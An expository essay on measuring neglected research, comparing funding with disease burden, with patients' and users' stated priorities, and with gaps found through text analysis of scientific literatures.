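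The regression is weaker evidence than it looks. A disease's burden in 2008 is nearly the same as its burden in 2019, so a regression that includes both can hardly separate their effects. Rearranging the two coefficients gives an estimated 0.55% rise in funding when burden rises by 1% between the two years, with a 95% interval from about −0.35% to 1.46%. This interval includes both no response and a fully proportional one. Funding in 2008 also reflects the burden of earlier years, so holding it constant removes that earlier influence.

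Carter and Gevorkian (2025), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, came to a harsher conclusion, describing the relationships between funding and burden as "mostly nonexistent". They compared 27 conditions using five measures of burden and 13 years of data between 1994 and 2019. AIDS distorted the results so much that they left it out of the main analysis. Even without AIDS, DALYs explained only 13% of the variation in funding in an average year and at most 5% in 2019. With AIDS included, burden explained almost none of the variation.

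Yet Ballreich and colleagues found that DALYs explained 29% in the same year, 2019. The two teams used somewhat different diseases, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Carter and Gevorkian compared percentages without taking logarithms. In the 2006 data, that choice alone lowers the figure from 33% to less than 1%. Carter and Gevorkian's result is correct for dollars, where a few large items determine the outcome, but it doesn't show that NIH ignores burden.

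Carter and Gevorkian attribute a decline after 2016 to Congress's decision to increase Alzheimer's funding. They add that some researchers responded by mentioning Alzheimer's in grants that had little to do with it. Part of the recorded increase may therefore be relabelling, which would inflate the observed funding in the ratio.

The National Academies committee on drug development used a simple ratio of NIH funding to the DALY rate in 2021. It listed ischaemic heart disease, low back pain, COPD, headache disorders, neck pain, gallbladder and biliary diseases, and psoriasis as having disproportionately low funding. Ballreich and colleagues had named eating disorders, uterine cancer and psoriasis, so only psoriasis is on both lists.

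The pain conditions are missing from the earlier list because they were not among the 46 diseases. Heart disease was among them, but the formula kept it off the list. In the 2019 figures of Ballreich and colleagues, ischaemic heart disease received $161 per DALY and uterine cancer $144, both about half the average of $313. The two are therefore about equally neglected by a simple ratio of funding to burden. But heart disease has 36 times the burden of uterine cancer, and with an elasticity of 0.55 the regression predicts only 7 times the funding. Heart disease received 40 times as much, so it lies above the regression line and uterine cancer lies far below it.

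COPD is the most consistent case. By the same figures, it received $22 per DALY, the least of any of the diseases, and lies further below the regression line than uterine cancer, although Ballreich and colleagues do not single it out.

### Comparing cancers with one another

Some researchers compare only related diseases, so that differences in the kind of research matter less. Berglas, Musheyev and colleagues (2025), in *Inequity of NIH cancer funding in the United States*, did this for 15 cancers from 2008 to 2023. Neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, received $14 million for each DALY per 100,000 people, while lung cancer received $300,000. They then predicted funding from DALYs and from Google searches, which they used as a measure of public interest. Stomach cancer was the most underfunded, by 198%, and brain cancer the most overfunded, by 64%. A shortfall can exceed 100% only as a share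 of actual funding, so the prediction for stomach cancer was apparently about three times what it received. Using Google searches has the same drawback as using charity revenue, since it lowers the predicted funding for cancers that few people search for.

They also classed leukaemia as underfunded. Yet Carter and Nguyen (2012), in *A comparison of cancer burden and research spending reveals discrepancies*, had classed it as overfunded, based on new cases, deaths, economic costs and years of life lost. A funding cut is unlikely to explain the reversal, because by Ballreich and colleagues' figures, NIH spending on leukaemia more than tripled between 2008 and 2019. The two teams agree that stomach and uterine cancer get too little funding.

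*Incidence, Mortality, and Federal Research Funding by Cancer Type in the US* (Mohindroo and Thomas, 2026) divides NIH's 2025 funding for each of nine types of cancer by the estimated number of deaths. Prostate cancer received $126,992 per death, breast cancer $69,800, pancreatic cancer $8,945 and small cell lung cancer $2,818. These differences are too large, because the paper estimates deaths by multiplying new cases by the share of patients who do not survive five years, and many people with prostate or breast cancer die of it later than that. The paper's method gives 5,219 prostate cancer deaths a year, while Gillum and colleagues used a World Health Organization figure of 38,000 for North America in 2004. With the older figure, prostate cancer would get about $17,000 per death, roughly 6 times as much as small cell lung cancer instead of 45 times. Per new case, the two receive almost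 the same amount, $2,667 for prostate cancer and $2,562 for small cell lung cancer.

### Burden and the value of further research

All these comparisons treat burden as a guide to where research money should go. Carter, Delarosa and Hur (2015), who compared 26 cancers in *An analysis of discrepancies between United Kingdom cancer research funding and societal burden*, openly state the assumption that each cancer's funding should ideally be proportional to its burden on society. But a funder with another million dollars to spend needs to know how much illness the money would prevent, which is its marginal value, and this can be small even for a disease with a heavy burden.

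Lichtenberg (2001) sets out the problem in a simple model in *The Allocation of Publicly Funded Biomedical Research*. Suppose that N₁ and N₂ people have two equally severe diseases, and that spending X on a disease gives a chance X^α of finding a cure, with α between 0 and 1 so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. To cure as many people as possible, the funder should divide its budget so that the last dollar does equal good on both diseases:

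N₁ × α × X₁^(α−1) = N₂ × α × X₂^(α−1), so X₁/X₂ = (N₁/N₂)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, a disease with twice as many patients as another should get four times the money. Funding in proportion to patient numbers is right only as α approaches zero.

Lichtenberg then allows research to be more productive on some diseases than on others, so that the chance of a cure becomes π × X^α, where π is the productivity of research. The best allocation then depends on π × N, where N is the number of patients. If one disease has twice as many patients as another but research on it is half as productive, the two should get the same amount of funding.

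The model can be used to calculate how large a difference in productivity would justify a given shortfall. Gun violence received 1.6% of the funding typical for its death rate. If α is 0.5, a funder following the model would provide so little only if research on gun violence were about an eighth as productive as research on a typical cause of death, since the square root of 0.016 is about 0.13. If α is 0.2, it would have to be about one twenty-seventh as productive. When α is 0.5, research on a cause that gets half its expected funding would need to be only about 30% less productive. Nobody knows the true α, but the objection is much weaker for very large shortfalls than for small ones.

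In the model, the elasticity of funding should be above 1, and the estimates for NIH are about half that. Lichtenberg warned against concluding that NIH gives burden too little weight. Some diseases may be a heavy burden because past research on them achieved little. If so, research productivity is lower where burden is higher, and a regression that omits productivity will underestimate the effect of burden. He tentatively thought that NIH's allocation was "pretty close" to the best one.

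The burden studies do little to measure productivity. Gillum and colleagues counted patents and articles in leading medical journals for each disease, and neither count helped predict funding once they included DALYs and charity revenue. But patents and articles are partly a product of earlier funding, so they are a poor guide to what new money would achieve. NIH often cites scientific opportunity to explain its choices, but Ballreich and colleagues find it hard to believe that the same diseases offered the best opportunities in 1996, 2008 and 2019. This is a good reason to doubt that opportunity explains the whole pattern of funding, though opportunity may still explain the funding of any one disease.

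Tractability is a weaker explanation for funding shortfalls that follow a pattern across many diseases. *Chronic conditions in women* reports that the gap between funding and burden is nearly twice as large for diseases more common in women as for those more common in men. Tractability would explain this only if the diseases more common in women were also harder to study.

Basic science creates a different problem, because its benefits spread across diseases. It accounted for about 55% of NIH's spending in the period that Gillum and colleagues studied, and they acknowledge that much of it can't be assigned to particular diseases. Even research on a single disease can help others. Carter and Gevorkian point out that HIV drugs helped researchers develop similar treatments for hepatitis C, so some of the apparent excess spending on AIDS produced benefits that the comparison doesn't count. Lichtenberg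 reduced the problem by limiting his model to the half of spending directly relevant to a disease, and Berglas and colleagues reduced it by comparing only cancers, but neither choice removes it.

Private money may also fill gaps in public funding. Gillum and colleagues could largely rule out other government agencies as the source of the missing funds, since the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs had combined research budgets of less than 7% of NIH's. They could not rule out companies, which spent 1.6 times as much as NIH on biomedical research in 2006 and did not publish a full breakdown by disease. *Financing of U.S. Biomedical Research and New Drug Approvals across Therapeutic Areas* (2009) divides funding from 1995 to 2005 into eight broad areas. NIH was the main funder for HIV/AIDS, other infectious diseases and cancer, and industry was the main funder for the other five, including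 heart and lung disease.

The National Academies committee compared the drugs that 6,576 companies had in development with the burden of disease projected for 2030. Cancer accounted for a far larger share of the drugs than of the burden, while cardiovascular disease, mental disorders and substance use disorders each accounted for a smaller share of the drugs than of the burden. Company research therefore does not seem to make up for NIH's low funding per DALY for heart disease, though effective and cheap heart drugs already exist. The committee had product counts rather than dollar amounts, so it could not add these figures to NIH's funding.

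Research changes the disease burden, which is the hardest problem for this comparison. American deaths from HIV/AIDS fell from about 45,000 in 1995 to 7,000 in 2013, largely because of new drugs. Each success made the disease look more overfunded, because funding continued while DALYs fell. Gillum and colleagues checked whether worldwide or projected future burden would justify the spending on AIDS, and found that it still exceeded the amount predicted from burden. That check doesn't account for how much illness would return if treatment or prevention lapsed, or how much more illness further research could prevent.

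Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, looked directly for an effect of research on burden. Across 38 disease categories, total NIH funding from 2006 to 2017 had no significant association with the percentage change in DALYs. Eleven years may be too short for research to reach patients, and burden also depends on much else, such as the opioid epidemic in the case of drug use. Diseases with more funding in 2007 had more DALYs in 2017, which they took to imply that research had helped, but a heavier later burden is not evidence of a benefit. More likely, both funding and burden change slowly, so diseases high on either in 2007 were still high in 2017.

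The objection makes it uncertain whether even COPD research is underfunded. Its funding is low under every rule, but companies were the main funders of research on lung disease, and Gillum and colleagues suggest that proven ways to prevent smoking may reduce the need for new treatments. But tobacco control does little for people whose lungs are already damaged. To tell how much of the gap is real, an auditor would need to know what companies spend on COPD and what patients still lack.

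## Comparing research with what patients, users and practitioners ask for

Disease burden measures how ill people are, but not what they want to know. Of two people equally disabled by COPD, one may want a better drug and the other may want to know whether exercise would help. An auditor can ask them and use their answers as the benchmark. This benchmark suits undone science because undone science is, by definition, research that somebody wants.

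In *The neglected heart of science policy*, Sarewitz and Pielke (2007) treat the comparison as one of supply and demand. Supply is the knowledge that a research portfolio produces, and demand comes from people who need knowledge to make decisions. They propose to survey both, sort them into comparable categories and see how well they match. Their example is American climate research, which cost more than $25 billion between 1989 and 2003. Scientific organisations set most of the agenda, while farmers, city planners, insurers and other likely users had little say. Sarewitz and Pielke suspected a poor match but had not yet tested for it.

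Users may lack an answer because nobody has done the research, or because the answer exists but hasn't reached them in a usable form. Sarewitz and Pielke cite regional water forecasts that could have improved decisions but went unused. More research would not have helped there. A benchmark based on demand therefore has to leave out questions that research has already answered.

### From a survey to a benchmark

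The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, has a procedure for doing this. It runs partnerships in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on the questions about a condition that they most want research to answer. The aim is to influence funders, but an auditor can use the procedure simply as a measuring instrument. In its guidebook, the James Lind Alliance (2021) allows 12 to 18 months for the following steps:

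1. A steering group sets the scope, and an open survey asks patients, carers and clinicians what they would like research to answer.
2. An information specialist discards submissions outside the scope, merges similar ones and rewrites them as research questions, keeping a record that leads back to the original wording.
3. The specialist checks the questions against systematic reviews, which are comprehensive summaries of the reliable studies on a question, and removes those already answered.
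4. Patients, carers and clinicians vote on the remaining questions, usually online, to produce a shortlist.
5. At a workshop, small groups discuss and rank the shortlist until everyone agrees on a top ten.

The auditor then sorts the research portfolio into the same categories as the questions and compares the shares. In the formula for the expected amount, E = b × N, b is now a category's share of the questions.

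The Alliance does not invite companies to take part, and researchers can vote only if they are also patients, carers or clinicians, because companies and researchers already influence the research agenda. This also keeps an auditor's benchmark separate from the portfolio being audited. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* describes a case without that separation. In 2015, a network of emergency researchers published a list of priorities drawn from 60 questions that its own members had submitted. Multi-centre studies have since addressed most of the priorities. Patients and families had no part in choosing them, so the close match shows that the researchers did what they planned but does not show whether they studied what patients wanted.

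The Alliance counts a question as uncertain if no up-to-date, reliable systematic review addresses it, or if such reviews show that the answer is uncertain. Its lists therefore include both questions that nobody has studied and questions that existing studies haven't settled. A listed question may even have twenty trials that nobody has reviewed, so the auditor still has to count the research on it before concluding that research is missing.

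### Drugs and other treatments

In *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000) made an early comparison for osteoarthritis of the knee. They searched for published and unpublished studies of treatments, then used focus groups and a postal survey to learn what the users of research wanted. Of the studies they found, 550 (59%) were about drugs and 238 (26%) were about surgery. Of the 67 people who answered the survey, 24 (36%) made knee replacement their first choice for research and 14 (21%) chose education and advice.

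The mismatch is clearer for education than for surgery. Treatments other than drugs and surgery made up only about 15% of the studies, and that included physiotherapy and other treatments as well as education, so the ratio for education was at most 0.7 and probably much lower. But there were so few respondents that a 95% interval around the 36% for knee replacement runs from about 25% to 48%. Surgery's 26% of the studies may have been close to what people wanted, depending on how many of those studies concerned knee replacement. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities*, a review of dialysis research, also points out that the arthritis study did not use an established method for finding out patients' priorities.

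The study helped to inspire the James Lind Alliance, whose first 14 partnerships later made a larger comparison possible. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, collected 149 priorities, which mentioned 126 treatments for conditions ranging from asthma and schizophrenia to pressure ulcers. They also sampled 1,682 trials registered between 2003 and 2012 that recruited patients in the UK, and sorted the treatments in both sets into the same categories.

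One broad category covers education, psychological and physical therapies, exercise, diet, social care and the organisation of services. It contains 74 of the 126 treatments in the priorities, or 59%. Non-commercial trials mentioned 1,069 treatments in all, of which 340 were in this category, so

E = (74 / 126) × 1,069 ≈ 628, and O / E = 340 / 628 ≈ 0.54

The table gives the same calculation for all three categories. The counts come from a correction by Crowe and colleagues, which changed 307 in the original table to 340.

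| Kind of treatment | Share of treatments in priorities | Non-commercial trials: found / expected | Ratio | Commercial trials: found / expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 397 / 195 | 2.0 | 689 / 146 | 4.7 |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 332 / 246 | 1.3 | 89 / 184 | 0.48 |
| Education, therapies, exercise, diet, services and other | 59% | 340 / 628 | 0.54 | 20 / 469 | 0.04 |

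The commercial figures are unsurprising, since companies mostly test products they can sell. The 0.54 ratio for non-commercial trials is more interesting, but several features of the comparison may make it too low.

The trials could be on any condition, while the priorities came from only 14. If pressure ulcers and strokes need more nursing and physiotherapy than the average disease, the priorities will include more of these treatments than the trials do, even if researchers neglect nothing. Comparing each condition's priorities with trials on the same condition would remove this problem.

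The classification also inflates demand in the last category, because Crowe and colleagues put priorities that named no particular treatment under "other". Their example is a question about which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, which a drug trial might answer. Such questions cannot easily explain the whole gap, though. If we drop them from the benchmark and leave the trials as they are, they would have to make up about 50 of the 74 for the ratio to rise to 1.

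Removing answered questions may have a similar effect. Suppose patients ask equally often about drugs and exercise, but researchers have run many more drug trials and settled most of the drug questions. The remaining questions will be mainly about exercise, while the portfolio still includes the old drug trials. The low ratio for exercise is then a sound guide to future research, but it exaggerates how badly past research matched demand. An auditor can measure the effect by sorting the removed questions into the same categories.

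Finally, Crowe and colleagues acknowledge that some of the priorities may call for studies that are not trials and so do not appear in the registry. They also note that the lists appeared too late to influence most of the trials, so the comparison measures whether researchers' choices matched patients' wishes, not whether researchers ignored a published list.

### Childhood cancer research since 2020

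A more recent comparison covers only childhood cancer and counts funding as well as studies. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, asked British funders for details of the projects they had supported between January 2020 and July 2025. They matched 452 studies, worth £113 million, to the 23 questions that a partnership had discussed at its final workshop. A second researcher independently coded a fifth of the studies and agreed with the first on 88%.

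Five of the 23 questions had no funding. One of them, how to make being in hospital a better experience, was the top priority of the children who took part. The table shows what happened to each of the children's top five priorities.

| Children's priority | Number in the joint list | Studies | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why children develop cancer and whether it can be prevented | 2 | 73 | £16.6 million |
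| Faster diagnosis and start of treatment | 4 | 15 | £2.6 million |
| A better experience in hospital | 6 | 0 | £0 |
| Treatment closer to home | 9 | 3 | £0.2 million |
| Emotional support for children and families | 11 | 3 | £0.4 million |

If every question deserved the same number of studies, each would have about 20, so a zero is striking, but it is not conclusive. Seventeen of the 63 funders contacted declined or did not reply, and two of those that declined believed they had funded relevant work. Six of the nine that never replied fund health research in general, and these may be the most likely to support work on hospital care. The study also left out research that was not specifically about cancer, so a project on how children in general experience hospital would not count. And the question mentions better food, internet and toys, which a hospital could provide without research. The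 zero is still fairly good evidence that the main funders of childhood cancer research don't regard this as their job.

At the other extreme, 365 studies (81%) addressed the question of how to find effective and kinder treatments. This question is so broad that most laboratory work on cancer drugs fits it, and 85% of these studies were preclinical, before testing in patients. Research on making treatments kinder could therefore be neglected within a category that looks very well funded. Only 16 studies addressed the separate question of how to reduce and manage the side effects of treatment. Because a study's funding counts under every question it addresses, the amounts for all the questions add up to about £140 million, £27 million more than the funders awarded.

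Few such audits exist. *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care* notes that large health funders in the UK, Canada and the United States do not appear to report how much of their research addresses questions that patients have identified.

### Rice research and national needs

Outside medicine, nobody has surveyed the users of research on a comparable scale, so auditors may have to infer demand from what people do. Ciarli and Ràfols (2018) did this for rice in *The Relation between Research Priorities and Societal Demands*. They took 105,356 documents published between 1983 and 2012 from CAB Abstracts, an agricultural database with good coverage of developing countries. They grouped the research into six topics using subject terms assigned by the database's librarians: pests and weeds, plant nutrition and yields, traditional genetics,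 genomics, human consumption, and production practices (including social and economic questions).

For each country and topic they calculated an index of specialisation:

index = (topic's share of the country's rice papers) / (topic's share of the world's rice papers)

This is an observed-to-expected ratio whose benchmark is the world average. It does not measure need, so Ciarli and Ràfols used regressions to test whether countries specialised in the topics that their circumstances called for. Their measures of need included rice yields, fertiliser use and the calories people get from rice. This design assumes only that there should be more research on a problem where the problem is worse, so nobody has to decide how many papers a given level of need requires.

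Some results fit that expectation. Countries with lower yields did more research on yields, traditional genetics and production practices. But countries that depended more on rice for calories did less research on human consumption. Genomics, which had become the largest topic, was unrelated to most of the measures, although within a smaller group of countries, those with more undernourishment did more genomics research. Ciarli and Ràfols conclude that demand explains research priorities only to a limited extent.

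The evidence for a mismatch is weaker than the evidence for a match, partly because the measures of demand can be interpreted in other ways. Countries that used more pesticide did less research on pests and weeds. Ciarli and Ràfols treat heavy pesticide use as a sign that farmers want such research, but it could also mean that farmers already have a method that works. Similarly, people who eat a lot of rice may want cheaper rice and have no interest in new ways of processing it.

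The regressions also include a constant for each country, which absorbs every lasting difference between countries, such as Bangladeshis eating far more rice than Americans. The results therefore depend on how each country changed over time. Ciarli and Ràfols themselves show that diets and uses of rice change slowly, so the data contained little change, and the regressions could easily have missed a real link between need and research.

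### How a list of demands can mislead

Any list depends on who takes part. The Alliance's partnerships rely on charities and professional bodies to publicise the survey, and people outside these networks may never hear of it. National averages can also hide differences between groups. Farmers who export rice want different research from farmers who barely feed their families, and the rice study could not separate the two groups. Ranking the questions separately for each group and recalculating the ratio would show whether the choice of group matters. It makes little difference for hospital experience in childhood cancer, because the question has no funding whether one uses the children's list or the joint one. Where the ratio does change, an average would hide a real disagreement, like the one among breast cancer advocates over environmental causes.

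People also ask only for research they can imagine, and researchers influence what they can imagine. Sarewitz and Pielke give the example of people with spinal cord injuries who want research on embryonic stem cells because scientists have promoted it, though other approaches might serve them better. An auditor could test for this by briefing a random half of the participants on a wide range of possible research before they submit questions. If the two halves produce very different lists, the survey is partly measuring what people have heard of. An easier check is to look in the recommendations of systematic reviews for questions that no participant raised.

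Specialists also overlook research topics, and asking patients can reveal them. The Alliance's asthma partnership proposed research on breathing exercises. The chair of a British group of respiratory researchers said the subject would otherwise never have emerged with so much support. A funder then paid for a randomised trial.

A more basic difficulty is that a ranking contains no quantities. The dialysis review found that only about 20% of clinical research addressed patients' top ten priorities, and that four of the ten received almost no attention. But a top ten list doesn't show whether the right share would be 30% or 90%. To get an expected number of projects for each priority, the auditor has to add weights, and the choice of weights can determine the result. Suppose a funder has 500 projects on ten ranked priorities, 30 of them on the last. With equal weights, we would expect 50 projects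 on each priority, so the ratio of actual to expected projects for the last is 0.6. If the weights fall steadily from ten points for the first priority to one point for the last, we would expect only about 9 projects on the last, and the ratio is 3.3.

The auditor should therefore try several sets of weights and report a shortfall only if it appears under every reasonable set. Better still, the auditor can ask participants to divide 100 points, or an imaginary budget, among the questions. The results also depend on how broad each question is. In the childhood cancer list, equal weights give the search for better treatments the same share as improving life with a Hickman line, a tube that stays in a vein for months. Splitting the treatment question into several narrower ones would raise the expected amount of treatment research without any change in what people want.

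Organised groups can dominate a list of priorities, sometimes with good results. According to Sarewitz and Pielke, pressure from the American gay rights movement led to faster testing and approval of AIDS treatments. But they warn that disease lobbies may also win benefits for their own members that do little for anyone else. An auditor who knows which organisation recruited each participant can rank the questions again, leaving out one organisation's members at a time. If a priority disappears without one charity's members, the auditor should attribute the demand to that charity and not to patients in general. The question may still be undone science, since a single group can have good reason to want an answer.

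Leaving out participants cannot reveal groups that never had a list. A partnership needs an organiser and at least a year of funding, and the public body that funds the Alliance does not normally pay for individual partnerships. Conditions without a well-organised charity may therefore have no record of what research people want. Comparing the Alliance's partnerships with a ranking of diseases by burden would show which conditions these are.

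## Finding gaps in the literature by text analysis

The comparisons so far all start from a list somebody drew up, such as a table of diseases or a set of patients' questions. Text analysis starts from the papers. A program processes the titles, abstracts or index terms of a whole literature, and the auditor looks for places where research seems to be missing. The method is inexpensive and can find gaps that no survey participant would think of. But most of the gaps it finds are not undone science, because the words in papers don't show what anybody outside the field wants to know.

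### Terms that never meet

The simplest method looks for two subjects that are both common in a field but never appear in the same article. Peng, Bonifield and Smalheiser (2017), in *Gaps within the Biomedical Literature*, applied it to PubMed, a free database of medical articles. Indexers tag the articles with terms from a fixed vocabulary, the Medical Subject Headings. If two terms A and B fell on articles independently of each other, the expected number of articles with both would be

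E = n(A) × n(B) / N

where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of articles with each term and N is the number of articles in the field. Peng and colleagues call a pair of terms a gap if E is at least 10 and no article has both.

In a field of 30,000 articles, one term might appear on 600 and another on 900. The first term is on 2% of all articles, so by chance it should also be on 2% of the 900 articles with the second term, or 18. If no article has both terms, the observed-to-expected ratio is 0 and the pair is a gap.

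The threshold of 10 guards against chance results, but it also excludes rare subjects. If two terms each appear on 100 of the 30,000 articles, the expected number of articles with both is 0.33, so the pair can never count as a gap. The method therefore cannot find a question that few researchers have mentioned, such as the one about short benzene peaks near refineries.

Peng and colleagues searched for ten diseases and ten biological processes in articles from 1987 to 2005. The number of gaps ranged from 10 for autism to 889 for protein aggregation. The team then checked which gaps researchers had filled by 2010, meaning that at least one new article had both terms. The average share filled per field was 30.7%. Researchers tended to fill a smaller share in fields with many gaps, so they filled only 25% of all 5,221 gaps.

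These results can also be used to test the assumption of independence, which fails badly. The average gap had an expected 17 joint articles by 2005, and the literatures then grew by roughly half. If the terms had been independent and had stayed as common as before, the average gap should have gained about eight joint articles in the next five years. It gained 0.46. Most of these pairs stay apart for a reason, and Peng and colleagues describe four:

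| Why the terms never meet | Example | Gaps that fit | Filled by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing rules separate them | "Tumor Cells, Cultured" and "Cell Line, Tumor" | 3 | not given |
| No meaningful connection | Assisted suicide and the enzyme thymidine kinase | 862 | 9.3% |
| Researchers are about to connect them | Unstable angina and heart rupture after a heart attack | 185 | 47.6% |
| Separate groups of researchers study them | Liver tumours and neurons, in research on cell death | 45 | 22.2% |

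They sorted the gaps by how often the two terms appear together elsewhere in medicine, whether the same people write about both, and how much vocabulary the titles share. The criteria cover only about a fifth of the gaps, so the reasons for the rest are unknown.

Thymidine kinase probably turns up in a search for "suicide" because cancer researchers use its gene as a "suicide gene", which makes tumour cells kill themselves. The search mixed two unrelated literatures, which may be why suicide had 698 gaps and researchers filled only 8.5% of them.

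A small calculation shows how such mixtures create false gaps. Suppose the field of 30,000 articles consists of two subfields of 15,000, one about patients and one about molecules. All 600 uses of term A are in the first and all 900 uses of term B are in the second. The formula still predicts 18 joint articles. If we calculate the expected number within each subfield and add the results, we get

E = (600 × 0) / 15,000 + (0 × 900) / 15,000 = 0

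and the gap disappears. The trouble is that this correction would also remove a real gap between the subfields, where the two groups have something to learn from each other and don't talk. Peng and colleagues think such gaps may be the most interesting, and they use shared vocabulary in titles to pick them out. But their list for biological processes includes verbal learning in rats (three times, for different kinds of laboratory rat) and reading in rhesus monkeys. Someone who knows the subject has to go through the list.

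Assuming that terms occur independently can also hide gaps. A drug and the disease it treats ought to appear together far more often than they would by chance. If two articles mentioning both are expected by chance and there are three, the formula shows no shortfall, though a doctor might have expected fifty.

Peng and colleagues argue that the gaps are not "neglected backwaters" because researchers filled so many of them. Articles that filled a gap also averaged 65 citations, compared with 52 for other articles on the same subjects. These results are useful to a scientist looking for a promising project. But whether a gap gets filled is close to the wrong test for undone science, because a question that funders systematically avoid will stay unanswered, and this test can't distinguish it from a meaningless pair.

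### Topic models

A topic model groups documents by the words they tend to share, so an auditor can see how much research there is on each of many subjects without defining the subjects first. Callaghan, Minx and Forster (2020), in *A Topography of Climate Change Research*, built one for climate research. The work goes in steps:

1. Collect the corpus, the set of documents to analyse. Callaghan and colleagues found about 406,000 papers on climate change in Web of Science up to the end of 2018, and 378,000 of them had abstracts. The corpus lacked some books, most reports published outside journals, and studies of subjects such as energy policy that never mention climate change.
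2. Choose the number of topics. They used 140, which makes an average of 2,700 papers per topic. A question with 20 papers would vanish into some larger topic.
3. Fit the model. The program finds sets of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each topic every abstract contains.
4. Label the topics. Somebody looks at the most heavily weighted words in each topic and gives it a name. "Coral" is clear, and so is "biochar", a charcoal that can store carbon in soil. But the labels also include "change", "global" and "countries", which don't identify any research question.
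5. Check stability. The fitting often starts from random values, so the auditor should repeat it from other starting points, with other numbers of topics and on random halves of the corpus. A topic that comes and goes is too weak to support a claim about a gap.

The arithmetic behind the fitting is easiest to see in latent Dirichlet allocation, the most common kind of topic model. (Callaghan and colleagues used a related method called non-negative matrix factorisation.) It treats each document as a mixture of topics:

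p(w | d) = θ(d,1) × φ(1,w) + θ(d,2) × φ(2,w) + … + θ(d,K) × φ(K,w)

Here p(w | d) is the predicted share of word w in document d, θ(d,k) is the share of topic k in the document, φ(k,w) is the share of word w in topic k, and K is the number of topics. Suppose an abstract is 70% about floods and 30% about insurance. If "river" makes up 5% of the words in the flood topic and never occurs in the insurance topic, the model predicts that 3.5% of the words in the abstract will be "river". The program adjusts the θ and φ values to fit the actual word counts as closely as possible. The sum of θ for one topic over all documents measures the amount of research on that topic, and can serve as O in the observed-to-expected ratio. The abstract on flood insurance counts as 0.7 of a paper on floods and 0.3 of a paper on insurance, so this method avoids the double counting caused by NIH's overlapping categories.

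In *Text analysis tools for identification of emerging topics and research gaps*, Westgate, Barton and colleagues (2015) applied latent Dirichlet allocation to research on ecological surrogates and indicators, which ecologists measure in place of something harder to measure. They found a strong emphasis on monitoring and managing fragmented ecosystems, and their gap analysis suggested a greater role for genetic surrogates. They add that such methods need care and complement systematic reviews.

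Genetic surrogates could emerge as a gap only because some ecologists had already written about them. Every topic in a topic model consists of words from the corpus, so the model can show that a topic is small or seldom combined with another, but it can't reveal a topic that the literature lacks. The Zika virus, for example, appears in 182 climate papers from 2014 to 2018 and in the title or abstract of none before. A topic model of the climate literature up to 2013 could not have had a Zika topic, however many topics the analyst chose. But virologists had known of the virus since the 1940s, so checking the climate literature against a list of mosquito-borne diseases would have shown that Zika was missing.

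A topic with few papers is not necessarily neglected either, because the model doesn't estimate how many papers to expect. In a doctoral thesis on climate change adaptation, Sietsma compared such a map with expert interviews and found that they agreed closely. This comparison is a useful check on whether the map describes the literature correctly, but experts who know the field mostly through its publications may overlook whatever those publications omit.

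### Checking the literature against a second corpus

The names of missing topics have to come from outside the literature. One source is a second corpus written by people with a different view of what matters, such as policy documents, accident reports or complaints to a regulator. The auditor measures each topic's share of both corpora and divides one by the other.

Callaghan and colleagues did this with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarise climate science for governments. For each topic they calculated

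representation = (topic's share of the papers the IPCC cites) / (topic's share of all climate papers)

Earlier writers had accused the IPCC of neglecting the social sciences. By its fifth report, of 2013 and 2014, social science had the highest ratio of any discipline, at 1.32, while engineering and agricultural science were under-represented. Among topics, adaptation had a ratio of 2.22, buildings about 0.30 and biochar 0.28.

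These are gaps in the IPCC's reports, measured against the research literature. Some probably reflect timing, because the biochar literature appeared only while the IPCC was preparing its fifth report. A different result bears on missing research. Among topics on reducing emissions, social scientists wrote about 30% of the papers on policy, prices and countries, but only about 5% of those on waste, biochar and cement. Callaghan and colleagues infer that if the IPCC needs more social science, it is because too little exists, and they suggest more social research on technical solutions. They also stress that their map can't determine how much research there should be, and acknowledge that human experts may be better at spotting under-researched niches.

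IPCC citations would make a poor benchmark for finding gaps in climate research, because the panel can cite only research that exists. The second corpus has to come from people who can mention a problem before anyone has studied it. Callaghan, Banisch and colleagues come closer to this in *Machine learning map of climate policy literature reveals disparities*. They compare research on climate policy with existing policies and with emissions, neither of which depends on what researchers publish.

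Suppose an auditor has 500 accident reports and 10,000 research papers, and 8% of the reports but only 0.2% of the papers concern a particular kind of failure. If research followed accidents, we would expect 800 papers on it. There are 20, a ratio of 0.025. Before trusting this gap, the auditor has to rule out a difference in vocabulary. An inspector may write that a valve "stuck" where an engineer writes of "actuator degradation", and a topic model may put the two in different topics, creating a gap where none exists. A model fitted only to the papers also has to place every accident report in an existing research topic, which hides the failures that nobody has studied. Fitting it to both sets together, with enough weight on the smaller one, avoids this.

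A fixed set of categories can serve the same purpose as a second corpus. Sietsma, Theokritoff and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to sort research on adaptation policy by type of policy, level of government and place. They found that most of the evidence came from the Global North and that relatively few studies covered information-based policies. Because a list of countries exists independently of the research, it can be used to identify countries with no studies.

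### Human genes that few people study

The best outside lists are catalogues of objects that exist whether or not anybody studies them, such as human genes. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) matched the official catalogue of protein-coding genes to the biomedical literature. It reports that 27% of the genes had never been the subject of a full publication, while 5% accounted for half of the literature. The analysis included only genes mentioned in at least one research paper, so the share of unstudied genes in the full catalogue may be higher.

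A catalogue of genes doesn't show how much research to expect on each one. Equal attention to every gene would be a poor benchmark, since some genes matter more than others. Stoeger and colleagues therefore compared attention with two signs of importance: whether people tolerate the loss of a gene, and whether large genetic surveys link it to a disease or other trait. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely to show such signs as the least studied, but they received 13 times the attention. This suggests that attention doesn't match importance, but the comparison exaggerates the mismatch, because sorting genes by attention makes the two ends of the list differ more in attention than in almost anything else.

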